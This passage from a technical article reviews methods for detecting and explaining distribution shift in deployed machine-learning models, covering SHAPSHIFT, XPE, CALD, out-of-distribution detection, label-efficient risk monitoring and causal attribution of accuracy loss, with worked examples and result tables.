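The result also depends on how we pair reference cases with current cases. In the exclusive-or example, if we pair the reference case (0, 0) with the current case (0, 1), and (1, 1) with (1, 0), only B differs within each pair, so B gets all the credit. With the other pairing, A gets all the credit. The predictions within each dataset are all equal, so sorting by prediction doesn't determine which pairing to use.

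*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) avoids pairing by explaining the change in the average prediction through changes in the shares of subgroups. The subgroups come from a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests. Suppose a tree gives a risk score of 0.5 to unemployed applicants, 0.3 to employed applicants on low pay, and 0.1 to other employed applicants. The share of applicants in employment falls from 80 to 60 per cent, and the share of employed applicants who are on low pay rises from 25 to 50 per cent. SHAPSHIFT calculates the average score for every combination of old and new shares.

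| Shares taken from the current data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.22 |
| Employment | 0.29 |
| Low pay among the employed | 0.26 |
| Both | 0.32 |

The fall in employment adds 0.07 if we change it first and 0.06 if we change it last, so its Shapley value is 0.065. The rise in low pay has a Shapley value of 0.035. Together they account for the whole increase of 0.10, because the tree's average depends only on the employment and low-pay shares.

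Most deployed tree models combine many trees, so the shares in one tree do not determine the average prediction. The full model's average may have changed even within a single leaf (a final group of cases) of that tree. SHAPSHIFT treats these changes as one extra factor and reports its Shapley value as the "unexplained" part. In the paper's toy example, the average rises by 0.341, of which 0.096, or 28 per cent, is unexplained. The method repeats the analysis for every tree and keeps the tree with the smallest unexplained share. For a breast cancer model with 100 trees, the unexplained share ranged from 0.4 to 31.2 per cent.

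For a neural network, SHAPSHIFT builds a substitute tree whose splits keep the network's average prediction within each leaf as similar as possible between the two datasets. On diabetes data, this tree left 8.1 per cent of the change in predictions unexplained, compared with 73 per cent for an ordinary substitute tree of the same size.

The main evaluation used 250 shifts between US states and years in census data, with models predicting outcomes such as income and health insurance. The unexplained share averaged below 6 per cent for every type of model. Bewley and colleagues also reweighted the data to restore one subgroup share at a time and compared the effect on the average prediction with the Shapley values. The median correlation was above 0.998. Two methods based on matching cases scored 0.875 and 0.755, but the researchers tested those by moving individual cases, so the scores are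 not fully comparable.

More than one explanation can leave only a small share of the change unexplained. A tree that split on pay before employment would have different subgroups and could account for the change just as completely. Bewley and colleagues acknowledge that a substitute tree can also give credit to a feature the network doesn't use. SHAPSHIFT also explains only averages. It could show the loan officer that falling employment raised the average risk score this month, but not why one applicant scored 0.5.

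### Shifting the features back

Decker and colleagues attempt the harder task of identifying, without current labels, which shifted features increase the model's errors. Their method, Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE), has four steps.

1. Match every current case to a reference case, choosing the matches that minimise the total squared distance. This is a form of optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost.
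2. Treat the matched reference case as the current case before the shift, and copy its label.
3. Restore some of the current case's features to their pre-shift values, run the model, and calculate its loss (a measure of error) against the copied label. Repeat for other sets of features.
4. Calculate each feature's Shapley value from these losses.

Copying the label makes sense if the shift changes what a case looks like but not what it is. Dirt on a camera lens is a good example, since a photograph of a shoe is still a photograph of a shoe. Formally, a shift is ε-approximately label-preserving if some transformation T turns the reference inputs into the current inputs, and the label probabilities at T(x) differ from those at x by at most ε for every reference input x. The difference here is total variation distance, the largest gap in the probability of any set of labels. If the loss never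 exceeds 1, then

|true loss − estimated loss| ≤ 2ε.

This is because both losses can be written as averages over the transformed inputs T(x). The model's predictions are the same in both, so only the label probabilities differ. If these differ by at most ε, the average of any quantity between −1 and 1 changes by at most 2ε. A loss between 0 and 1 has half that range, so the bound could be ε. With ε = 0.05, the estimated error rate would be off by at most five percentage points.

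The bound offers limited reassurance. It assumes that we know T, but XPE has to estimate T by matching cases. It also covers only the total loss, not how that loss is divided among features. The image experiments use cross-entropy, a loss with no upper limit. The assumption also fails under concept shift, such as the recession in the credit example.

Decker and colleagues tested the attributions on images they had corrupted themselves in eight ways, including fog, spatter and extra brightness, so they had the original of every image. They restored random sets of 64 pixels to their original values and measured how much the model's loss recovered. If an attribution is right, restoring pixels with high attributions should produce a large recovery. The test score is the correlation between the recovery and the total attribution of the restored pixels.

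They compared XPE with two shortcuts. "Attribution × shift" keeps a pixel's ordinary SHAP value if a KS test detects drift in that pixel, and otherwise sets it to zero. "Attribution difference" is the change in a pixel's SHAP value between the matched images, which resembles attribution drift. The table gives the lowest and highest correlation across the eight corruptions.

| Images | XPE | Attribution × shift | Attribution difference |
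|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.45 to 0.82 | −0.04 to 0.31 | 0.01 to 0.32 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.58 to 0.82 | −0.01 to 0.09 | 0.00 to 0.06 |
| Abdominal organs | 0.27 to 0.81 | −0.02 to 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.25 to 0.79 | −0.01 to 0.10 | −0.01 to 0.08 |

On three of the four image sets, both shortcuts were nearly useless for predicting which pixels would restore performance. When the whole image gets brighter, nearly every pixel drifts, so the KS test removes few pixels and "attribution × shift" is mostly the ordinary attribution. That attribution explains the model's prediction rather than its loss, which is what the experiment measured.

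XPE had some advantages in this test. Both XPE and the test work by shifting features back, and corrupting an image satisfies the label-preserving assumption by design. The copied labels were right more than 85 per cent of the time. The "attribution × shift" shortcut differs from Fiddler's score, which multiplies by the size of the drift and uses importance averaged over the reference data. The results are strong evidence against combining importance and drift in general, but they don't measure how well Fiddler's formula works.

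A second check gave more mixed results. Decker and colleagues removed the 5 per cent of pixels that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much of the damage from the shift remained. When they removed the pixels XPE ranked highest, 20 per cent of the damage remained for clothing images, but 96 per cent for chest X-rays.

XPE did much worse on tabular data, which most of these dashboards monitor. The researchers deleted a quarter of the values in one column and filled the gaps with the column's average. They then correlated the column's score with the true change in loss, for two models on each of four datasets. XPE's correlation was between 0.03 and 0.12 in seven of the eight cases and 0.43 in the other. The correlation for "Attribution × shift" was between −0.15 and 0.06. XPE was better, but an operator could not rely on either method.

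### Later tests

Work since 2024 has added to the doubts about attribution drift. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added noise to several datasets and checked whether the most important features changed. On simulated data, a random forest's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.85, but its top five features kept the same order. On household spending data, the AUROC barely changed (0.870 to 0.866), but only one of the top three features kept its rank. An alarm based on changes in the ranking would therefore have missed the drop in performance on the simulated data and raised a false alarm on the household data.

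Averaging probably accounts for some of this. Noise makes a feature's value too high for some people and too low for others, so individual predictions get worse while the average size of the attributions stays about the same. The consequences can be serious. When Zafar and colleagues shifted age and race in criminal-risk data, the false positive rate for the protected group rose from 38 to 70 per cent, yet age was not among the top five attributions before or after. Their system combines attributions with drift detectors and a substitute tree, and it raised an alert in every experiment, including one where AUROC did not change. The experiments therefore do not establish that it can distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones.

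*DriftGuard* (2026) reports a more favourable result, that changes in SHAP values can identify the causes of drift in supply-chain forecasts and guide repairs better than error-based methods alone. However, forecasters soon learn the actual sales, so they can check a suspected cause against real errors, which a bank waiting years for defaults cannot do.

Two 2026 papers also cast doubt on XPE's reliance on matching. *Reliable Modeling of Distribution Shifts via Displacement-Reshaped Optimal Transport* (2026) found that ordinary optimal transport recovers the features behind a known shift less accurately than a version guided by some observed before-and-after pairs. A factory replacing a camera could collect such pairs by photographing the same objects with both cameras, but a bank cannot observe the same applicants with and without a recession. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution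 Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that optimal transport estimated performance well after a data-pipeline fault but badly when the population itself had changed.

Multiplying drift by importance is still a quick way to decide what to check first, particularly with hundreds of features, because it filters out those the model ignores. In the bank example, it wrongly ranks income first. If the team replaces this month's incomes with incomes drawn from the reference data and runs the model again, the refusal rate stays at 37 per cent, which rules income out. Doing the same for missed payments brings the rate back to 33.5 per cent. If restoring the top-ranked features one at a time has no effect, the team should try low-ranked features and pairs of features, since the exclusive-or shift and the faulty fraud flag would both have scored zero.

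## Does unusual input mean a wrong prediction?

An operator may not mind that predictions have changed if they are still right. Without labels to measure accuracy, people usually check whether the inputs look unusual instead. The loan officer might do this for one applicant, taking a high anomaly score as a sign that the prediction is more likely to be wrong. This assumes that a model does worse on data unlike its training data. That assumption needs testing, because models can do well on unusual data and badly on ordinary data.

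### Fourteen shifts, seven of them benign

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) ran a large test with two tabular foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL. Developers train such a model once, on millions of synthetic datasets. A user then gives it a table of labelled cases and some new cases, and it predicts labels for the new cases without further training.

The researchers split 14 datasets into reference data and current data that differed in a known way. For example, the reference data for a forest-cover task came from land between 2,000 and 2,500 metres, and the current data from above 3,000 metres. They set each detector's threshold so that about 5 per cent of reference batches would trigger a false alarm, then counted the alarms on batches of 128 current cases.

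They called a shift harmful if TabPFN's accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. Seven shifts were harmful, with falls from 7.4 points for online comments to 83.5 points for forest cover. The other seven were benign, so a perfect detector would never raise an alarm on them.

Two of the 15 existing detectors in the test measure distance between representations, the vectors of internal activations that the model computes for each input. The nearest-neighbour detector averages the distance from each current case to the five closest training cases. The other uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the joint test that missed every shift in Singh's simulation but was far more sensitive here. Both caught most of the harmful shifts but also flagged most of the benign ones.

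| Benign shift | Change in accuracy (points) | Nearest-neighbour false alarms | MMD false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income: men to women | +9.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Hospital readmission: emergency to planned admissions | +2.3 | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews: new reviewers | −1.5 | 22% | 34% |
| Credit default: university to graduate school | −2.8 | 100% | 100% |
| Census income: different US states | −3.1 | 77% | 100% |
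| Bank marketing: before and after September 2008 | −4.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Celebrity photos: hair colour and gender paired differently | −4.5 | 100% | 46% |

Each detector raised an alarm on every batch for five of the seven benign shifts. In Adult Income, the women's data differed from the men's, but the model was more accurate for women (91 per cent) than for men (82 per cent). Fewer women had high incomes, so a prediction of low income was right more often.

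The false-alarm counts for the last two rows are less serious than those for the first two. The 4.8-point margin, √(ln(1/0.05)/1,280), is a conservative allowance for sampling noise and does not reflect how much lost accuracy a user can tolerate. In bank marketing, accuracy fell from 90.2 to 85.9 per cent. With 1,280 independent cases from each period, the standard error of that difference is about 1.3 points, so the fall was probably real, and a bank might well want an alarm for it. This reasoning does not justify the alarms in the first two rows, because accuracy rose there.

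### Why a large shift can be harmless

Nguyen and colleagues explain the false alarms with a short argument about where a model makes its errors. Let M be the error region, the set of input–label pairs (x, y) that the model gets wrong. The model's error rate is the probability of M, so if p₀ is the reference distribution and p₁ the current one,

fall in accuracy = p₁(M) − p₀(M) = E₀[(r − 1) × 1_M].

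Here r is the ratio p₁/p₀ for each pair, 1_M equals 1 inside the error region and 0 outside it, and E₀ is the average over the reference data. Pairs outside M contribute nothing, so accuracy changes only when probability moves into or out of the error region. A distance detector also responds to movement among cases the model gets right.

Suppose a credit model has an error rate of 5 per cent for salaried and self-employed applicants and 40 per cent for students. The table shows three ways the mix of applicants could change while each group's error rate stays the same.

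| | Error rate | Reference | Shift A | Shift B | Shift C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 5% | 60% | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Self-employed | 5% | 30% | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| Students | 40% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| Share of applicants that moved | | | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Overall error rate | | 8.5% | 8.5% | 12% | 5% |

In shift B, the share of students doubles, so r = 2 for them. Wrong predictions about students made up 4 per cent of all reference cases, so doubling the share of students adds 4 points to the error rate. The fall in salaried applicants removes half a point, which leaves a net rise of 3.5 points. Shift A moves four times as many applicants as shift B but has no effect on accuracy, because it swaps one low-error group for another. Shift C is as large as shift B but improves accuracy by 3.5 points. A detector that measured only the amount of movement would rank shift A first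 and give B and C the same score.

Concept shift can make more of a model's predictions wrong without changing the inputs. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by scrambling the meaning of the labels in ten datasets while leaving the inputs alone. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points. They measured detection by AUROC, here the probability that a monitor ranks a random shifted batch above a random unshifted one, so 0.5 is chance. On nine of the ten datasets, their monitor's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. When they simulated label shift, accuracy barely changed in most datasets, but the AUROC reached at least 0.92 on seven datasets.

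### Testing whether a model can contradict itself

Other monitors measure disagreement between versions of a model. Models trained on the same data tend to agree about familiar cases and to disagree more about cases where they are likely to fail. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (2025), Nguyen, Shui and colleagues use this tendency to build a monitor called D3M. It trains the model's last layer to produce a range of plausible scores for each case instead of a single set. For each batch, D3M draws many alternative sets of predictions from that range and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's actual predictions. If this rate is below 8 per cent for 95 per cent of reference batches but reaches 15 per cent this week, D3M raises an alarm.

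D3M needs no labels after deployment and no access to the training data. It provably detects harmful shifts and ignores benign ones under certain assumptions about the shift and the correct labels, but an operator without labels cannot easily check those assumptions.

CALD, the monitor in the 14-dataset study by Nguyen and colleagues, adapts the idea to tabular foundation models. It has three steps.

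1. Take a set of labelled reference cases and a batch of unlabelled current cases.
2. Retrain the model's final layers for 50 small steps with two aims: to predict the reference labels correctly, and to contradict its own original predictions on the current batch.
3. Record the loss on the labelled reference cases, and raise an alarm if it is lower than for 95 per cent of ordinary reference batches.

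A low loss triggers the alarm because it is a sign that the current batch differs from the reference cases. If the batch resembles them, the two aims conflict because the model has to give similar cases opposite answers, so the loss stays high. If the batch occupies a different part of the representation space, the model can reverse its predictions there with little effect on the reference cases, so the loss falls.

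The comparison below averages the results over the seven benign and seven harmful datasets. The model's confidence is the highest probability it assigns to any label.

| Monitor | Benign batches with no alarm | Harmful batches with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| CALD on TabICL | 57% | 95% |
| CALD on TabPFN | 47% | 77% |
| Model's confidence | 45% | 95% |
| MMD | 17% | 94% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 14% | 86% |

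CALD clearly raises fewer false alarms than the distance detectors. Its advantage over the model's own confidence is small on TabICL, and on TabPFN it misses many more harmful shifts than confidence does. The comparison also somewhat favours CALD, because the researchers chose its learning rate for each dataset using data they knew to be shifted. A fixed rate gave nearly the same average AUROC, though results for individual datasets changed a lot. CALD's guarantee that at most 7 per cent of unshifted batches raise an alarm applies only when the rate is fixed.

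That guarantee does not cover benign shifts, and CALD raised an alarm on at least 92 per cent of batches for both bank marketing and hospital readmission. On TabPFN, it raised an alarm on every credit-default batch. The error-region argument applies to CALD too, because its loss depends on where the whole batch lies in the representation space, not only on the cases the model gets wrong. Even CALD's success on Adult Income is misleading, because its loss separated men from women perfectly but was higher for women, and the alarm responds only to a lower loss.

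Nguyen and colleagues therefore added a second test, which measures how far the model's average confidence on the current batch falls below the average probability it gave the correct labels in the reference data. They ran both tests on TabPFN with a fixed learning rate. They counted one of the harmful datasets twice because they had encoded its images in two ways.

| Condition for an alarm | Benign batches with no alarm | Harmful batches with an alarm |
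|---|---|---|
| CALD | 50% | 80% |
| Fall in confidence | 76% | 97% |
| Both | 83% | 77% |

The combination improves on CALD, as the researchers say, but their results for individual datasets show that testing only for a fall in confidence also did better than CALD. The only benign dataset on which this simpler test always raised an alarm was bank marketing, where accuracy had probably fallen. An operator who wants to catch harmful shifts would do better here with the simpler test. However, it relies on the model's confidence, so it would raise no alarm if the model stayed confident while making mistakes.

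### What a detector can tell about one input

Averaging over 128 cases removes much of the noise, but the loan officer has only one applicant. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether a single input comes from a distribution other than the training distribution. It differs slightly from anomaly detection, because a rare case can still belong to the training distribution.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual detectors measure something other than where an input came from, and can be a poor guide to it. Distance-based detectors measure whether the input's representation is far from those of the training data. Confidence-based detectors measure whether the model is unsure which of its known labels to assign.

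Their clearest example is an image classifier trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. They showed it pictures of dogs, which it was bound to get wrong because it had no label for them. They scored each picture by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a representation is from the nearest class average, allowing for how much the features normally vary. The score barely separated dogs from the three training classes, with an AUROC of 0.537 (chance is 0.5). The model could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so its representations of cats and dogs were similar.

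A better distance measure can improve detection only up to a point. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the representations of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. Even with the largest model they tested, its AUROC on a difficult set of new classes was below 0.95. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance did worse, partly because it includes many features that don't help. Restricting it to the most useful directions in the representation space improved the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But directions chosen to detect one set of new images made detection of other sets worse, and an operator does not know in advance which unfamiliar inputs will arrive.

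Confidence has different weaknesses. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard image dataset, contain several objects, so a model's confidence in any one label is reasonably low. Confidence separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Models are also often confident about images unlike anything in their training data. Across 14 models, confidence thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

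Some of these failures matter only if the aim is to detect a new distribution. Li and colleagues took a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another and tested it on SNLI, a different dataset for the same task. At a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar examples, using confidence to flag unusual inputs caught fewer than 5 per cent of the SNLI examples. This is a clear failure of OOD detection, but both datasets use the same three labels, so a user would not want the new examples flagged if the model labels them correctly.

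The two aims can conflict. The researchers used a technique called outlier exposure, which trained an image classifier to be uncertain about a broad collection of unfamiliar images. The classifier became better at detecting most kinds of new classes, but its accuracy fell by more than 10 per cent on altered images of the classes it knew. For shifts such as noise or a new camera, classifying the image correctly is more useful than flagging it.

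Modelling the training distribution directly doesn't solve the problem either. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x comes from another distribution depends on the ratio p(x | other)/p(x | training), and a model of the training data supplies only the denominator. In an example from Li and colleagues, the training data follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and the unfamiliar data follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the training data assigns −2 and +2 the same low density, so a detector based on it gives both the same score, although −2 is far more likely to be a training case. Its AUROC is 0.86. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it fit the training data very badly, but its density then falls steadily as x increases across the data. The detector now ranks +2 as more suspicious than −2, and the AUROC rises to 0.92.

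### Distance or confidence for finding errors

We can directly test how well a score finds wrong predictions. This task is called failure detection, and its AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a random correct prediction as more trustworthy than a random wrong one. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2024) measured failure detection and OOD detection on the same medical images.

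They trained classifiers on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without written annotations. They then tested the classifiers on held-out images of the same kind and on 478 images that contained a ruler or annotations. The rulers and annotations have no clinical meaning, so the diagnosis should not depend on them. The table gives the range of AUROCs across two types of network and the two image collections.

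| Score | Detecting rulers and annotations | Detecting wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.73 to 0.77 | 0.52 to 0.62 |
| Model's confidence | 0.49 to 0.56 | 0.62 to 0.66 |

Distance was much better at finding unusual images, and confidence was better at finding errors. The other 14 scores mostly followed the same pattern. But confidence had an AUROC of only 0.64 for finding errors, which means that, given one correct and one wrong diagnosis, the model was more confident in the correct one 64 per cent of the time. A doctor could not safely use that confidence to accept or reject a single diagnosis.

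The researchers also copied each of the 478 images and covered the ruler or annotations in the copy with pixels from elsewhere in the image. They then ran the classifier on both versions to see whether the mark had changed the diagnosis. In some cases the mark made the model more confident, perhaps because it resembled a pattern that went with one diagnosis in the training data. Some diagnoses were correct only when the mark was present.

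These cases are a problem for using failure detection to measure trust. When Anthony and Kamnitsas discarded the low-confidence predictions, the remaining ones were more accurate, but a larger share of those on marked images were right only because of the mark. A failure-detection score counts these predictions as successes. If a hospital later used rulers for a different group of patients, the model's reliance on the ruler could produce confident wrong diagnoses.

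Discarding the most distant images removed more of the ones with marks, but predictions on the remaining images were sometimes less accurate than on the original set. Applying both filters worked best, giving higher accuracy and fewer predictions influenced by the marks, but it discarded more cases. This suggests using distance to find inputs that need checking and confidence to find predictions likely to be wrong. The evidence is fairly narrow because it comes from two small image collections, each with one kind of artefact.

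### Monitoring with a few labels

A monitor with some correct labels can measure errors directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends an earlier method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that needed a label for every case it used. The new method combines a small labelled sample with a larger unlabelled one.

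A second model, which can be a large language model or even the deployed model, supplies synthetic labels for the unlabelled cases. These may be wrong, so the method uses the labelled cases to correct the estimate. Suppose that the deployed model's error rate appears to be 6 per cent on 10,000 unlabelled cases, judged by the synthetic labels. On 200 labelled cases, the synthetic labels give an error rate of 7 per cent and the true labels give 12 per cent. The synthetic labels therefore understate the error rate by five points, and the corrected estimate is

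6 + (12 − 7) = 11 per cent.

This estimate is right on average, however bad the synthetic labels are. Good synthetic labels make it more precise than an estimate from the 200 labelled cases alone, so the monitor can raise an alarm sooner. Poor ones can make it less precise, so the method adjusts how much weight it gives the synthetic labels.

The monitor then calculates a lower bound L_t on the average error rate since deployment and an upper bound U₀ on the error rate in the reference data. It raises an alarm when

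L_t > U₀ + ε,

where ε is the rise in errors that the operator is willing to tolerate. If the reference error rate is at most 7 per cent and the operator tolerates two more points, the alarm requires evidence that the average since deployment exceeds 9 per cent. The operator also chooses a limit, such as 5 per cent, on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs.

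This guarantee holds for any type of shift. The women in Adult Income would trigger an alarm only by chance, because the model's error rate is lower for them, while concept shift can trigger one even if the inputs stay the same. A label-free monitor cannot both avoid alarms on harmless input shifts and detect this kind of concept shift.

The labelled cases must be a random sample of the current data. A hospital could arrange this by asking doctors to review randomly chosen scans. A bank would find it harder, because it has no labels for the applicants it refused. Averaging the error rate since deployment can also delay an alarm. Suppose a model has an error rate of 5 per cent for a year and then 15 per cent. With a tolerance of two points, the average does not exceed 7 per cent until the fourth bad month, even if the monitor measures every error rate exactly.

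If a team can get the labels, this is a much better test of whether a model still works than any measure of unusual input. But the alarm depends only on how often the model is wrong, so the team has to find the cause of the errors separately. A credit model's error rate might rise from 8.5 to 12 per cent because more students have applied, or because a recession has made existing types of applicant more likely to default, and the alarm could be the same in both cases.

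## Can a fall in accuracy be traced to its cause?

Once a team has labels, it can try to explain the fall in accuracy. In the credit example, it would work out how many of the extra errors come from a larger share of students and how many from the recession. Of all shift statistics, these methods have the best claim to be explanations, because they start from the model's errors and discount changes in the data that don't affect them.

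### Dividing the loss among causes

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use Shapley values to divide a change in performance among the processes that generate the data. The user supplies a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The graph splits the joint distribution into one factor per variable:

p(v₁, …, vₙ) = p(v₁ | causes of v₁) × … × p(vₙ | causes of vₙ).

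Each factor represents a causal mechanism in the world, such as how income affects default, not a computation inside the model. The method sets some mechanisms to their current form, leaves the others in their reference form, and estimates the model's loss under that combination. A mechanism's share is its Shapley value, calculated from these losses.

Suppose that student status is the only variable that affects default. The two mechanisms are then the mix of applicants, p(x), and the relation between applicant type and default, p(y | x), and both change in a recession.

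| | Reference | Current |
|---|---|---|
| Students' share of applicants | 10% | 20% |
| Error rate for students | 40% | 50% |
| Error rate for other applicants | 5% | 8% |
| Overall error rate | 8.5% | 16.4% |

The overall error rate would be 12.0 per cent with the new mix and the old error rates, and 12.2 per cent with the old mix and the new error rates. The new mix adds 3.5 points if it changes first and 4.2 if it changes second, so its share is the average, 3.85 points. The new relation adds 3.7 or 4.4 points, so its share is 4.05. The two shares add up to the whole rise of 7.9 points. A mechanism gets a share of zero if its change doesn't affect the loss, however large the change, and a negative share if its change reduces the loss.

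The effect of a shift in the inputs can depend heavily on what else has changed. Zhang and colleagues derive exact shares for a model that predicts φx when the correct label is θx plus noise. Between the two datasets, the mean of x goes from μ₁ to μ₂ and θ goes from θ₁ to θ₂, while the variance of x stays at σ². For squared error,

share of p(x) = ½(μ₂² − μ₁²) × [(θ₂ − φ)² + (θ₁ − φ)²]

share of p(y | x) = (σ² + ½μ₁² + ½μ₂²) × [(θ₂ − φ)² − (θ₁ − φ)²].

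Suppose φ is 0.9, θ₁ is 1, and the mean of x rises from 0 to 1. If θ stays at 1, the share of p(x) is 0.01. If θ falls to 0.5, the share of p(x) is 0.085, even though the movement in x is the same.

Nobody can observe the new mix of applicants with the old relation, so the method estimates the loss for that combination by reweighting cases in the reference data. If the share of students has doubled, each student in the reference data counts twice. Reweighting is impossible if the reference data contain no students. The method also requires labels from both periods, a correct causal graph with every variable observed, and mechanisms that change independently of one another.

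The causal graph is the hardest of these to supply, and a wrong one changes the answer. In the clinic where flu rises from 10 to 30 per cent of patients, the error rate of a model that predicts "no flu" for everyone rises by 20 points. Flu causes coughing, so the correct mechanisms are p(flu) and p(cough | flu). Only the first has changed, so the method attributes all 20 points to it. If the user draws the arrow from cough to flu instead, the mechanisms are p(cough) and p(flu | cough). Both have changed, and the method attributes 4.9 points to the first and 15.1 to the second. The shares still add up to 20, but the result now shows two changes when there was only one, the rise in flu. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, reversing the graph also spread the effect of one change over two mechanisms.

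In a simulation with five mechanisms, the method assigned the loss to the right ones when it was given the correct graph. The researchers also tried a shortcut that averages the SHAP values of the shifted features, much as some dashboards multiply drift by importance. The shortcut failed completely when the loss came from a change in how the labels arose, because it can only divide the loss among the model's inputs.

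Their main test on hospital data used a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained it on patients from the Midwestern United States, after removing some of the older ones, and applied it to 250 patients from the South. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5 per cent, to the difference in age. When the researchers added older Midwestern patients to the training data and retrained the model, the gap in Brier score shrank by 36.6 per cent. Retraining on the few Southern patients helped less. This is good evidence for the share attributed to age, since changing the supposed cause had roughly the predicted effect. The researchers did not check the shares for the other mechanisms in this way.

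Results in medical imaging are much noisier. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, studied models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans from 53 patients. When the labels came from a different annotator, the change in annotation got an average share of 7.4 per cent and the change in images 1.6 per cent. When the scans came from a different centre, annotation got 2.6 per cent and images 6.5 per cent. In both cases the factor that had changed got the larger average share, but the spread around those two averages (±8.9 and ±9.1) exceeds the averages themselves, so a hospital comparing just two sites could not rely on the result.

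### Covariate shift or concept shift?

A team without a causal graph can still ask how much of the loss comes from p(x), which is covariate shift, and how much from p(y | x), which is concept shift. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, point out that the relation between inputs and labels can only be compared for kinds of cases that appear in both datasets. Their method, DISDE, therefore builds a shared distribution that gives most weight to inputs common in both:

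s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)],

where p is the reference distribution and q the current one. It then moves from p to q in three steps. The first changes the inputs from p to s under the old relation, the second changes the relation while the inputs stay at s, and the third changes the inputs from s to q under the new relation. The first and third steps measure covariate shift and the second measures concept shift.

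In the credit example, students make up 13.6 per cent of the shared distribution, and the steps add 1.26, 3.95 and 2.69 points. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler rule that always changes the inputs first. The three rules give slightly different answers for the same data.

| Rule | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
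|---|---|---|
| Inputs first, then the relation | 3.50 points | 4.40 points |
| Shapley average | 3.85 points | 4.05 points |
| Shared distribution | 3.95 points | 3.95 points |

None of them is wrong. The new mix and the higher error rates reinforce each other, and each rule allocates their joint effect differently.

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on a model that predicts employment from census data. They trained the model on data from West Virginia, leaving out education, and its accuracy fell from 70 per cent there to 61 per cent in Maryland. DISDE attributed 6.3 points of the fall to concept shift, with a standard error of about one point, and 2.1 points to covariate shift. After they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland was 70 per cent.

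A large concept-shift term can result from a shift in an input the model lacks, even if the underlying relationship between inputs and outcome is unchanged. Here it arose because people in Maryland have more education, which was not among the model's inputs. DISDE correctly indicated that reweighting the existing data would not be enough, but it did not identify education as the missing input, which the researchers knew because they had removed it.

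DISDE can also help a team choose between repairs for covariate shift. In one test, the training data contained only people aged 25 or under, and nearly all of the loss (17.2 points) came in the third step, which covers cases that are rare or absent in training. Collecting data on older people raised accuracy from 66 to 73 per cent. In another test, young people were only over-represented, and more of the loss came in the first step. Reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69 to 80 per cent.

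The split between covariate shift and concept shift depends on how a team describes the inputs. In a test on satellite images, Cai and colleagues applied DISDE to the representations in two networks that classify land use. For an ordinary network, covariate shift accounted for the entire loss of 7.4 points. The other network had been trained to make old and new images hard to tell apart in its representations. It lost almost as much, 7.0 points, but concept shift accounted for 5.3 of those points. The training had removed most of the difference between old and new images from the representations without making the predictions much better.

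### Which features, and for whom?

Knowing that covariate shift caused most of a loss still leaves an engineer with dozens of features to check. Feng and colleagues score each set of features by how well a shift in those features alone would reproduce the pattern of losses across different groups of people:

score = 1 − average of (actual change − reproduced change)² / average of (actual change)².

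Suppose errors rose by 10 points among older patients and by 2 points among an equal number of younger ones. If a shift in one diagnosis alone would have produced rises of 9 and 2 points, that shift scores 1 − 1/104, or 0.99. The method then uses Shapley values to turn the scores for sets of features into scores for individual features. It doesn't need a full causal graph, but it has to assume a form for each partial shift, for example that the chosen features affect the others and not the reverse.

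The method was applied to a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The model's accuracy was 70 per cent for general patients but 53 per cent for patients with heart failure, and the drop was mainly due to covariate shift. Almost every feature's average differed significantly between the two groups, so a list of shifted features did little to explain the drop. The method gave the highest scores to two diagnoses, one for drug-induced or toxic conditions and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission. Most other features contributed little or nothing. Clinicians found this plausible, because over 80 per cent of the hospital's heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. There were too few data to tell which of the two diagnoses mattered more.

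An average can also hide a serious problem in one group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method that looks for such groups with two stages of statistical tests. The user first chooses a minimum group size, such as 5 per cent of cases, and a tolerance τ for lost accuracy.

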